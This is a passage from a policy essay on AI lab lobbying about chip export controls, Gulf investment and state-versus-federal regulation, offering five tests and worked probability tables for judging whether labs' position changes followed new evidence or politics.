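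Amodei replied within days in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold each year as methods improved. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before V3 for a few tens of millions of dollars, and Sonnet was still better in many respects. By the end of 2024, a similar model should therefore have cost a quarter to a third as much to train, or $7.5 million to $10 million if Sonnet cost $30 million. DeepSeek's $5.6 million was lower, but V3 was a weaker model, so Amodei considered it in line with this trend.

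DeepSeek itself said that the $5.6 million also left out earlier research and failed experiments. Amodei cited a report that the company had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. He thought some were not yet covered by the controls, some had shipped before a ban, and some were very likely smuggled. He argued that DeepSeek showed the controls had gaps, and that a complete ban would have left it with fewer chips.

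Amodei also argued that when training gets cheaper, labs spend the savings on better models. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. A company can smuggle tens of thousands of chips but probably not millions, so well-enforced controls could determine whether China had such systems at the same time as the United States.

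Anthropic added evidence three months later in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Since late 2021, American labs had increased the computing power behind their largest models about fivefold a year, and Chinese labs about threefold. At those rates, an American lab would use nearly five times as much computing power as a Chinese lab that had been level with it three years earlier. Epoch rated some of its estimates for individual models as speculative, and the slower Chinese growth since late 2021 does not prove that the controls caused it, since the controls began only in October 2022.

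Another piece of Anthropic's evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the chip embargo was the main constraint and that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power to get the same results. But MIT Technology Review, Anthropic's source, attributed the doubling to less efficient engineering, which Liang mentioned as a problem in addition to the embargo. He was also speaking in July 2024, months before V3 showed how much his engineers had improved.

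The best argument against chip controls is that chips matter less to a follower than to a leader. A shortage gives a lab a reason to find efficient methods, and a follower can learn from the leader's published work or train on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation). In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. Amodei has a good answer on efficiency, because American labs can also adopt published methods and run them on more chips. His answer on distillation is less complete, because chip controls don't prevent a company from copying a model's outputs.

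If controls were widening the American lead, one would expect Chinese models to fall further behind. In January 2025 Amodei put DeepSeek's model close to American ones that were seven to ten months older. In September 2026 Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, estimated that the gap between the leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors, many of them Chinese, had narrowed to just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The two estimates use different methods and aren't directly comparable, but neither suggests that the American lead is growing.

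Supporters of the controls can correctly reply that China never faced strict ones. It had the H20 for most of the period, rented restricted chips abroad until November 2026, and obtained smuggled ones. Without the controls, Chinese labs might have been ahead. But this argument depends on a policy that nobody has tried. The record better supports the modest claim that chip shortages slowed Chinese labs' use of computing power than Anthropic's 2025 claim that controls would "extend and cement" the American advantage.

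### Anthropic's position

Anthropic asked for more over time, but in the same direction. In April 2025 it recommended that the Trump administration keep the diffusion rule and strengthen it, for instance by lowering the number of chips that Tier 2 buyers could order without a licence. It also recommended more money for enforcement and larger allowances for Tier 2 countries with well-protected data centres. Anthropic expected that by 2027 training could cost ten times more in countries limited to older chips.

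After Trump cleared the H200 for export, Amodei told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the decision was "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In the geopolitics section of his June essay, he argued that democracies should share chips and equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He called MATCH and OVERWATCH a good first step. He also rejected the administration's policy of spreading American technology around the world, because he thought AI would be the main source of military power and a nation three years behind in AI would be hopelessly outmatched.

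On 30 November he asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access to data centres from there. InfoCom reports that he also wanted measures to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets, and tougher action against distillation. By asking for these additional measures, he partly conceded the argument about followers, because chip controls alone would not stop Chinese labs from copying American ones.

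By late 2026 Amodei was also arguing for the controls on the grounds that a larger lead over China would give American companies room to develop models more carefully. He wanted labs to wait 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. If Congress required this and the lead really is four months, the wait could use up about three-quarters of it, though labs could still do other research in the meantime. With a one-year lead, it would use up about a quarter. Chip controls therefore help his case for slowing down. Trump, by contrast, has justified lighter rules by arguing that China might catch up.

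### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia mainly argues that bans create its competitors. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that licensed sales preserve American influence in China and that shutting Nvidia out could help Huawei build a protected home market (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Huawei could use the revenue from that market to improve its chips, and then sell them elsewhere. In May 2025 Huang called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about 50%.

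Nvidia's argument is reasonable, though the company has an obvious interest in it. The main difficulty is that Huawei lacked manufacturing capability rather than customers. Anthropic's comment cited estimates that only about 20% of the units made of one Huawei chip were free of defects, and that the newer 910C did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. A protected market helps Huawei less if it cannot buy the machines to make better chips. The MATCH Act is therefore a partial answer to Huang, if the Netherlands and Japan cooperate or the United States can enforce its own restrictions. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these machines, gets about a fifth of its revenue from China. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML could still service restricted machines there with American permission.

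Nvidia and Anthropic argued publicly about smuggling. In a post about its 2025 comment on export controls, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, The Business Times reported. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them, but his admission showed that Anthropic was right that smuggling was a real problem.

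### OpenAI and the Gulf

OpenAI's March 2025 filing, which put preemption first, also proposed its own version of the three tiers. OpenAI wanted more countries in Tier 1, including any that committed to using AI in ways that increased their citizens' freedoms. Countries with a record of letting chips reach China would be in Tier 2 until they improved. China and a few aligned countries would stay in Tier 3. OpenAI also proposed that Tier 1 countries ban Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's chips, and Chinese models that created security risks. These bans would have protected American networks and also kept DeepSeek out of some of OpenAI's markets.

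The scheme matched OpenAI's plans to expand abroad. On 22 May 2025, nine days after the administration withdrew the diffusion rule, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42, Oracle, Nvidia and others. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100-class chip, including cooling and networking, that could power roughly 140,000 chips, nearly three times the UAE's Tier 2 import cap under the old rule. An approved American cloud company might have built part of the cluster under that rule, but the project was much easier for OpenAI without it. In October 2025 OpenAI's infrastructure chief said Oracle was helping it deal with export controls, and the company had also explored sites in Argentina and Norway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025).

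OpenAI's filing had defined Tier 1 by citizens' freedoms, and the UAE is not a democracy. By that standard, it is hard to see why Abu Dhabi was among the first places outside the United States to get a cluster on this scale, unless American influence and Emirati money mattered more than OpenAI's definition suggested. OpenAI could argue that it is better for the UAE to depend on American technology than on Chinese.

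At a press dinner in August 2025, Altman questioned whether export controls work. Asked whether it was reassuring that fewer chips were going to China, he said, "My instinct is that doesn't work." He thought the government might restrict the wrong thing, and that China could build its own factories or find workarounds. The dinner came a week after news of Nvidia's 15% deal on the H20. His point about workarounds was fair, since DeepSeek had found several. But OpenAI did not make his view a formal position, and five months earlier it had supported "strict export controls" on China in writing.

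OpenAI then said little about export controls. Its June 2026 blueprint gave them a single line, a call to "strengthen export controls" that did not name China. In October Politico reported that the company had stopped pushing for strict limits just as members of Congress were preparing to attach them to the defence bill. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) quotes a congressional aide's complaint that OpenAI's silence "is doing Nvidia's work for it".

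Nvidia's financial support for OpenAI is one possible explanation. Nvidia finalised a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. In August it agreed to supply all the chips for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI will lease, and to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase. A lobbyist gave Politico a different explanation, saying that OpenAI had "got the message" and did not want to challenge Trump.

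By 12 November, OpenAI had privately told lawmakers that it supported tighter controls on chips and equipment, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*. OpenAI also publicly backed stronger controls in its new policy blueprint for data centres. It gave much the same reason as Amodei, that an American lead in chips would let labs pace development responsibly and give governments time to strengthen oversight.

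The lobbyist's explanation fits OpenAI's return to supporting controls better than the explanation about money does. OpenAI still depended on Nvidia in November, but opposing Trump on chips had become much less risky. The Democrats had won both chambers the week before, and Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the day of the Bloomberg report, though he returned 11 days later. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, also spoke that day of a growing consensus for limits, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI had been considering the measures for months, so the scandal probably affected the timing more than the decision.

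### Cloud companies and the remaining labs

Microsoft and Google objected to the diffusion rule more than to controls on China. In February 2025 Microsoft's Brad Smith urged the administration to drop the numerical caps on Tier 2 countries but keep the security standards for data centres. He pointed out that Tier 2 included friendly countries such as Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel. He argued that if these countries could not count on American chips, they would turn to China, as many countries had done for 5G telecoms equipment.

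Microsoft had a clear interest in looser export controls, because it sells computing power from data centres around the world. In November 2025 it said its spending in the UAE would reach $15.2 billion by 2029. But the rule also gave it an advantage, because the approval scheme that let companies exceed the caps was mainly for the biggest American cloud companies, according to SemiAnalysis. Smaller or foreign cloud companies would have found it harder to expand. Microsoft opposed the rule anyway, so it presumably valued free expansion more than protection from weaker competitors.

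Microsoft also reportedly backed the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to let American customers buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Microsoft therefore opposed limits on where it could install chips but supported limits that left more chips for it to buy. Congress dropped the measure that year after Nvidia lobbied against it.

Google complained in its March 2025 filing that the rule put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It supported what it called balanced controls and more resources for the agency that enforces them. Google designs its own AI chips, so it depends less on Nvidia than its competitors do and has less to gain from a rule that limits Nvidia's exports.

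The best-documented sign of Google's view in 2026 is a letter from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. In September ITI urged Congress to remove all three chip bills from the defence bill. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that ITI called this the "broad consensus position" of its members. Two months later OpenAI was reported to support what ITI had opposed, so the consensus was either loose or short-lived. The letter is therefore not enough to establish Google's own position.

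Meta and xAI have said much less about chip controls in their own names, and their interests differ. xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia in November 2025 with Humain, a state-backed company, so a return to country caps could hurt it. Meta earns little from selling access to models and uses its chips mainly for its own products.

Chinese competition gives OpenAI and Anthropic a further commercial motive to support chip controls. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the labs' safety views were "very genuinely held" but that cheaper open-weight models made the labs vulnerable. Chip controls would protect the labs only if the controls slowed the development of future Chinese models, because American businesses can already download current ones and run them on legally bought chips.

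### What does Anthropic's position cost it?

Anthropic loses little directly if Nvidia sells fewer chips to China. It may even gain, because chips that stay in the United States add to the supply for American buyers. It also uses chips from Google and Amazon, so Nvidia has less power over it than over many other customers. Its support for the controls is therefore weaker evidence that it will sacrifice its own interests than its willingness in 2024 to accept liability for catastrophes.

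In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, although no export rule required it to. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $5 billion at the time, so a loss of $300 million would have been roughly 6%. This is the clearest case of Anthropic losing money for its position on China.

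In September 2026 Anthropic also left ITI over the chip bills. Curi reported that this followed another break with the industry that summer, when Anthropic was the only major company that did not directly sign a letter supporting open-weight models. It is hard to measure how much Anthropic lost by leaving, since it can lobby on its own, but it can no longer influence what ITI asks for on other subjects.

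Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic in November 2025, six months after the two companies argued publicly about chip smuggling. Anthropic continued to criticise chip sales to China after the deal, which weakens the idea that a lab must stay silent if it takes Nvidia's money. OpenAI had larger financial ties to Nvidia, but Anthropic's case suggests that OpenAI also had a choice about whether to criticise the sales.

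Gulf investment is the harder case for Anthropic. In 2024 the company reportedly refused Saudi investment on national-security grounds. In July 2025 WIRED published an internal message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He wrote that this would probably enrich "dictators", and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle on which to run a business.

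Anthropic treated Gulf investment differently from large training clusters in the Gulf. It opposed the clusters because a government that hosts the chips could seize them or use them for military advantage, while a shareholder without voting control gets only a financial return. The distinction is sound but limited. A government with 140,000 chips on its territory could threaten to take them, whereas an Emirati fund that owns 1% of Anthropic cannot use its shares to train a model.

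Amodei acknowledged that the promise of future investment could give the funds soft power, which would make it harder for Anthropic to refuse them other things later. He proposed taking what money the company could get without conditions and refusing any further demands from investors. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-led another in February 2026.

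Since then Anthropic has not softened on China. It opposed the H200 sales, backed the three bills and left ITI. Its position on the Gulf is less clear. Amodei's June 2026 essay made China the target of the controls and did not mention Gulf data centres, although he had opposed them in the message to staff a year earlier. He also wrote that his coalition of democracies could gradually admit "less naturally aligned" countries if they met its standards, so the UAE could one day qualify. He did not mention that two Gulf funds were among Anthropic's investors.

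## Did the changes follow new evidence or changed circumstances?

OpenAI cited safety when it returned to supporting tighter chip controls in November 2026. It announced the change a week after an election that had made it less risky to disagree with Trump about chips. Safety, the election or both could explain the decision. Most of the labs' changes since 2023 are similarly ambiguous, so judging them requires a list of possible explanations and a way to tell them apart.

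### Four explanations

A lab may change its position because it has learned something new about risk. If one of its models finds serious flaws in widely used software, for example, the lab may conclude that the rules it supported a year ago are too weak. Evidence can also support lighter rules, such as when several generations of models cause no catastrophe.

The lab's finances or competitors may have changed instead. A required review before release costs a lab more as its sales grow, so a lab might have supported such reviews in 2023 and opposed them in 2026 without changing its mind about the danger.

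A change in the political climate can also lead a lab to ask for something it had always wanted, or to stop asking for something it can no longer get. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Companies that preferred light rules now had a government that welcomed their argument. Abiri sees the same rhetoric in the filings that OpenAI and Google sent to the White House a month later, both of which described AI policy as part of an international race.

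Finally, a lab may be bargaining, changing its offer while its aim stays the same. OpenAI wanted to displace much the same state laws in 2026 as in 2025, but it offered far more in exchange. In late 2025, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Sen. Brian Schatz promised that Democrats would block the bill if it included the amendment, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*. Supporters then needed to offer more to get preemption passed.

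A lab might support stricter rules after an election because it is bargaining for preemption of state laws, or because it always wanted strict rules and now has a better chance of getting them. A lab that was bargaining would keep asking for preemption and offer more in return, while one that always wanted strict rules would stop asking once it could get them without preemption. Anthropic came close to dropping the demand in November 2026, when Amodei accepted that states could impose stricter rules than Congress.

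A policy change can have several explanations. Mythos gave Anthropic evidence of a dangerous capability and, according to Bullock, also made the Trump administration more interested in testing models. Anthropic's revenue was also growing quickly, which gave it a commercial reason to want rules that bound its rivals too. The evidence may explain why Anthropic wanted stronger rules, and the politics may explain why it asked for them in June. Deciding whether a change followed evidence or circumstances means asking which of them was necessary for the change to happen.

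Specialists disagree about why companies support regulation. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 anonymous interviews, conducted in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and foundations. A policy analyst thought some companies could sincerely care about public health and safety. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want the law to copy what they already did, so that competitors would have to match it. Others suggested that companies wanted a political advantage over an unpopular rival. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that built general-purpose models, so these are informed guesses about motives. They also recruited partly through people they knew, so the number of interviewees who held a view is weak evidence of how common it is among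 experts.

### Five tests

Timing is most useful for ruling out explanations, because a break-in in July cannot have caused a proposal in June. It is weaker evidence that an event just before a change caused it, since something important happens in AI nearly every month.

**Prior trigger** is whether the lab had said in advance what would change its mind. This criterion is most useful when a lab says the science is too young for regulation, because that argument can postpone a law forever. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how that could happen. Companies present their safety tests as rigorous enough to run voluntary policies, under which a model that reaches a certain capability must get stronger safeguards. They also call the science of testing "nascent", and so not ready for binding law. Further research then makes the voluntary policies look more credible, which weakens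 the case for replacing them.

Yew and Judge quote OpenAI's 2023 comment to the government and Amodei's 2024 response to SB 1047 as examples. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not test what either company intended or claim that the safety methods fail. There is also an innocent interpretation, which is that a method might be good enough for a company policy but not for a law, because laws are harder to change.

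A stated condition or date for reconsidering helps to separate the two interpretations, because a lab that is sincerely waiting for better science can say what would be enough, or at least when it will look again. Amodei did this loosely when he told Newsom that more prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years. Anthropic proposed compulsory outside evaluation just under two years later. The OpenAI comment was apparently the same one that supported licensing, so in 2023 the company was not using the immaturity of the science to argue for voluntary rules alone.

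The **cost** test is whether the new position hurts the lab more than its rivals. A lab has little reason to fake a request that damages it, but only costs beyond those of its existing practices should count. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, argues that legislators who rush to restrain AI companies may end up relying on those companies for expertise. A lab that expects to help write the details could therefore support a rule that looks costly.

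**Comparison** means checking whether labs with the same evidence changed their positions in the same way. If they did, evidence is the more likely cause only if their circumstances differed, because companies dealing with the same president can make the same change without having learned anything. The test also requires evidence that all the labs could see. Last August, for example, OpenAI knew more about its agents' behaviour than Google did.

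**Conduct** here means whether a lab's lobbying and funding match its words. The AI Now Institute, a research group, complains in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that much of the industry fought SB 1047 as hard as it could, although the bill covered only a very narrow class of models. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They cite two news reports, one of them apparently Perrigo's article on OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, so their claim is not independent of that story. Conduct can show whether a lab means what it says, but it reveals less about why the lab changed its mind, because a company can sincerely hold a position that it adopted for money.

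### How much can timing show?

Suppose a lab asks for stricter rules a month after one of its models behaves dangerously in a test. The test may have changed the lab's mind, or the lab may have wanted preemption and offered stricter rules in return.

Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that the test changed the lab's mind and that the lab was bargaining. If the test changed the lab's mind, a request within a month is fairly likely, say 60%. If the lab was bargaining, the test did not affect the date of the request, but worrying results are common enough that one would still come in the month before it, say, 40% of the time. The odds that the test changed the lab's mind are then 60:40, so the timing raises the probability only from 50% to 60%.

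The observer then learns that a year earlier the lab had said this kind of result would make it ask for stricter rules. She also learns that rival labs saw the result and did nothing.

| Observation | Probability if the test changed the lab's mind | Probability if the lab was bargaining | Ratio | Odds for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1:1 (50%) |
| The request came within a month of the test | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5:1 (60%) |
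| The lab had named such a result in advance | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 3.75:1 (79%) |
| Rivals saw the same result and did nothing | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | about 1.9:1 (65%) |

A trigger set in advance is stronger evidence than the date of the change because it is less likely to arise by coincidence. The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A sceptic who starts at 1:4 odds that new evidence prompted the change would reach only about even odds after learning both the date and the trigger.

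Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the observations are independent under each account, and a lab's own explanation usually isn't independent of the date. A lab that had already decided to bargain and wanted a respectable reason would pick one from the previous month's news. A press release citing the dangerous test would then be about equally likely under either account, and would add almost no evidence beyond the date.

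### The tests applied to five changes

No one can assign probabilities to these cases with much confidence, so the table lists only the result of each test and the explanation that fits best.

| Change | Timing | Prior trigger | Cost to the lab | Comparison | Conduct | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: from licensing to preemption | After a new president took office, but the shift began in 2024 | Pointed towards more regulation | None; it removed costs | Microsoft also dropped licensing; Anthropic did not ask for preemption | Matched | Changed circumstances, mainly political |
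| OpenAI, 2026: from voluntary to binding rules | June proposal followed the failure of preemption; August request followed the Hugging Face attack | None that fits | Moderate, in exchange for preemption | Anthropic moved too; Google, Microsoft and Meta did not clearly | Mixed; it backed several state bills late | Bargaining in June, evidence in August |
| Anthropic, 2026: from transparency to binding rules | Two months after Mythos, with politics also changing | Yes, but vague | Moderate; it kept its liability | OpenAI moved the same month | Mostly matched, except for the October draft | Evidence for the direction, politics for the amount |
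| Anthropic, 2026: dropped pause pledge | During very fast growth and before any federal law | No; it already had rivals in 2023 | None; it removed a cost | No close equivalent | Fits its later calls for limits on everyone | Competition |
| Chip controls, 2025–26 | OpenAI's renewed support became known after the midterms; Anthropic's position was steady | None for OpenAI | Anthropic lost some sales; OpenAI risked offending Nvidia and Trump | Same evidence, different conclusions | Anthropic left a trade group; OpenAI went quiet for months | OpenAI: political opening. Anthropic: no reversal to explain |

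OpenAI's 2025 change is the clearest example of a shift that new evidence about risk doesn't explain. Its models were getting closer to the biological capability that Altman had once given as a reason for licensing, yet it asked for less regulation. Microsoft stopped supporting licensing around the same time, which suggests that both companies were responding to the same circumstances, and the new administration is the most obvious explanation. But Kwon sent his letter against SB 1047 before that administration took office, so OpenAI's rapid growth may have started the shift.

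OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint looks like bargaining, because the company kept asking for preemption and offered more in return. The mandatory federal test fits this explanation least well. OpenAI may have included it to win over Democrats, or because it thought the test was a good idea. The August request to California is a better example of learning from evidence, because it invited scrutiny of the kind of incident that had just embarrassed OpenAI.

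Anthropic's move to binding rules is the only change that passes the prior trigger test, because Amodei's January 2026 essay had set out a trigger beforehand. But Anthropic decided for itself that Mythos was strong enough evidence, and a trigger that the lab interprets itself is weaker evidence than one an outsider could check. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI does not help much either, because OpenAI published its blueprint eight days before Anthropic's framework, and both labs could have been responding to Mythos or to the same unusually receptive Congress. Politics better explains why Anthropic asked for less in October and more again in November.

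Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason for dropping its pause pledge, so this change requires less inference. The verdict leaves open whether Anthropic feared losing customers or feared that less careful labs would take the lead, since either fear would have led it to drop the pledge. In November it decided to postpone its next model, which shows that it was still somewhat willing to slow down alone.

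Every company saw DeepSeek's results in the same week, but they disagreed about chip export controls. Amodei saw a reason to tighten the controls, while Nvidia's chief executive later called them a failure and Altman came to doubt that they worked. The evidence was the same, so something else must explain the disagreement, most likely each company's interests or its prior views about China.

These verdicts depend on how much the labs published. Google's position in 2026 might have changed for any of the four reasons, or not at all, but the tests only work on changes that are publicly visible.

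### Do larger studies show the same pattern?

Five changes at two or three companies are too few to show how the industry usually behaves. Researchers have used larger samples, but mostly to study influence at a single point in time rather than why positions change.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, examined change over time in 14 texts published between 2017 and early 2025, two each by Altman, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman and three venture investors. He labelled sentences that treated technology as the answer to social problems, and sentences that acknowledged risks or proposed other remedies. He then took the difference between the two weighted counts, adjusted for the length of the text. After ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, the texts became more polarised and, overall, leaned further towards technology as the answer.

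This agrees with the labs' retreat from strict rules between 2023 and 2025, but it is thin support. Pérez-Urbina measured faith in technology, not requests to governments. Amodei's two texts are 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy and a 2024 essay on the benefits of AI. Remarks about a safety policy are bound to mention risks and non-technical remedies, which both lower the score, so the difference may reflect the subject more than a change of mind. Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis are missing because they had published no text that met the criteria. The sample also ends more than a year before OpenAI and Anthropic turned to binding rules.

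If labs changed their positions because of new evidence, one might expect their filings to cite it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, trade associations and civil society groups cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Businesses cited mostly websites, and 64% of their citations to their own research papers were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

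Tran and colleagues concluded that companies probably do not overwhelm regulators with information through public comments alone. They also thought that the low citation rate conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. That is a fair criticism of what companies submit, but it does not show that companies lack evidence. A lab's most relevant evidence may be an unpublished test result, which it cannot cite or may not want to reveal. The 709 business comments also come from all kinds of firms, and the published comparison does not separate frontier labs from the rest. The researchers did not examine how commenters used each source, or whether any citation affected a rule.

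Wei and colleagues focused more on what companies want from regulators. Most of their interviewees worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition. One thought companies were not yet trying to shut out rivals through regulation because they had not yet successfully commercialised their products. That reason no longer holds because OpenAI and Anthropic now each earn $10 billion or more in a quarter. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost billions of dollars, and this argument has become stronger.

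In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts also said that companies exert influence through agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen named direct advocacy, and ten named influence over academic research. A lab's published safety policy can set the agenda by giving legislators a ready model for a law. SB 53 fits this description because it turned the labs' existing practice into a legal duty, though Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation is often beneficial.

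*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) makes the largest claims about capture. The researchers analysed 100 articles around four events between 2023 and 2025, and counted 249 instances that fitted known patterns of capture. The most common justifications included the claim that regulation stifles innovation and complaints about red tape. But the count depends on what journalists chose to cover and how the researchers defined a pattern. One of the researchers, Zeerak Talat, acknowledged in Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of Big Tobacco and Big Pharma* that the study could not establish a causal link between attempts at corporate capture and people's loss of influence.

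### Can a self-interested position be correct?

OpenAI told California that states lack the classified knowledge to test models for biological weapons risks. OpenAI benefits from this argument, but it may still be true. That depends on what such tests require and who has the expertise to run them. A legislator who rejected the claim because OpenAI made it could assign the tests to an agency that can't perform them.

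Motives are also a poor guide because almost everyone in the debate has something to gain. Anthropic gains if the law requires what Anthropic already does, Nvidia gains from chip sales, and Andreessen Horowitz gains if its startups face fewer rules. Wei and colleagues note that companies sometimes accuse others of regulatory capture when the accusation serves their own interests.

Their definition of capture does not consider motive. A policy counts as captured if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence, so a rule that a company wanted for selfish reasons but that benefits the public would not qualify. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's related point that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not prove capture. The definition also applies to well-meaning companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier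 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not involve corruption. A lab's staff could persuade Congress to adopt a weak audit rule that they sincerely believe in, and their sincerity would not make the public any safer.

Abiri criticizes both the motives behind the AI race argument and its premises. He writes that the argument persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want simple stories. This may explain its popularity, but it cannot show that the argument is wrong. He also tests the argument's premises, including the claim that deregulation can produce a lasting lead. According to figures he cites, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If accurate, these figures cast doubt on the premise even if every company believes it, but if they are wrong, pointing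 to the companies' interests would not support his conclusion.

Motive matters more when outsiders have to rely on a lab's word, as they do with unpublished test results, and it helps predict what a lab will do next. If OpenAI accepted duties in exchange for preemption, it might lose interest in a well-funded CAISI once the state laws were gone, whereas a lab that wanted the tests for their own sake would keep lobbying for them. Congress could avoid having to guess by delaying preemption until the federal tests were running, which would give OpenAI a reason to support CAISI's funding whatever its motive.
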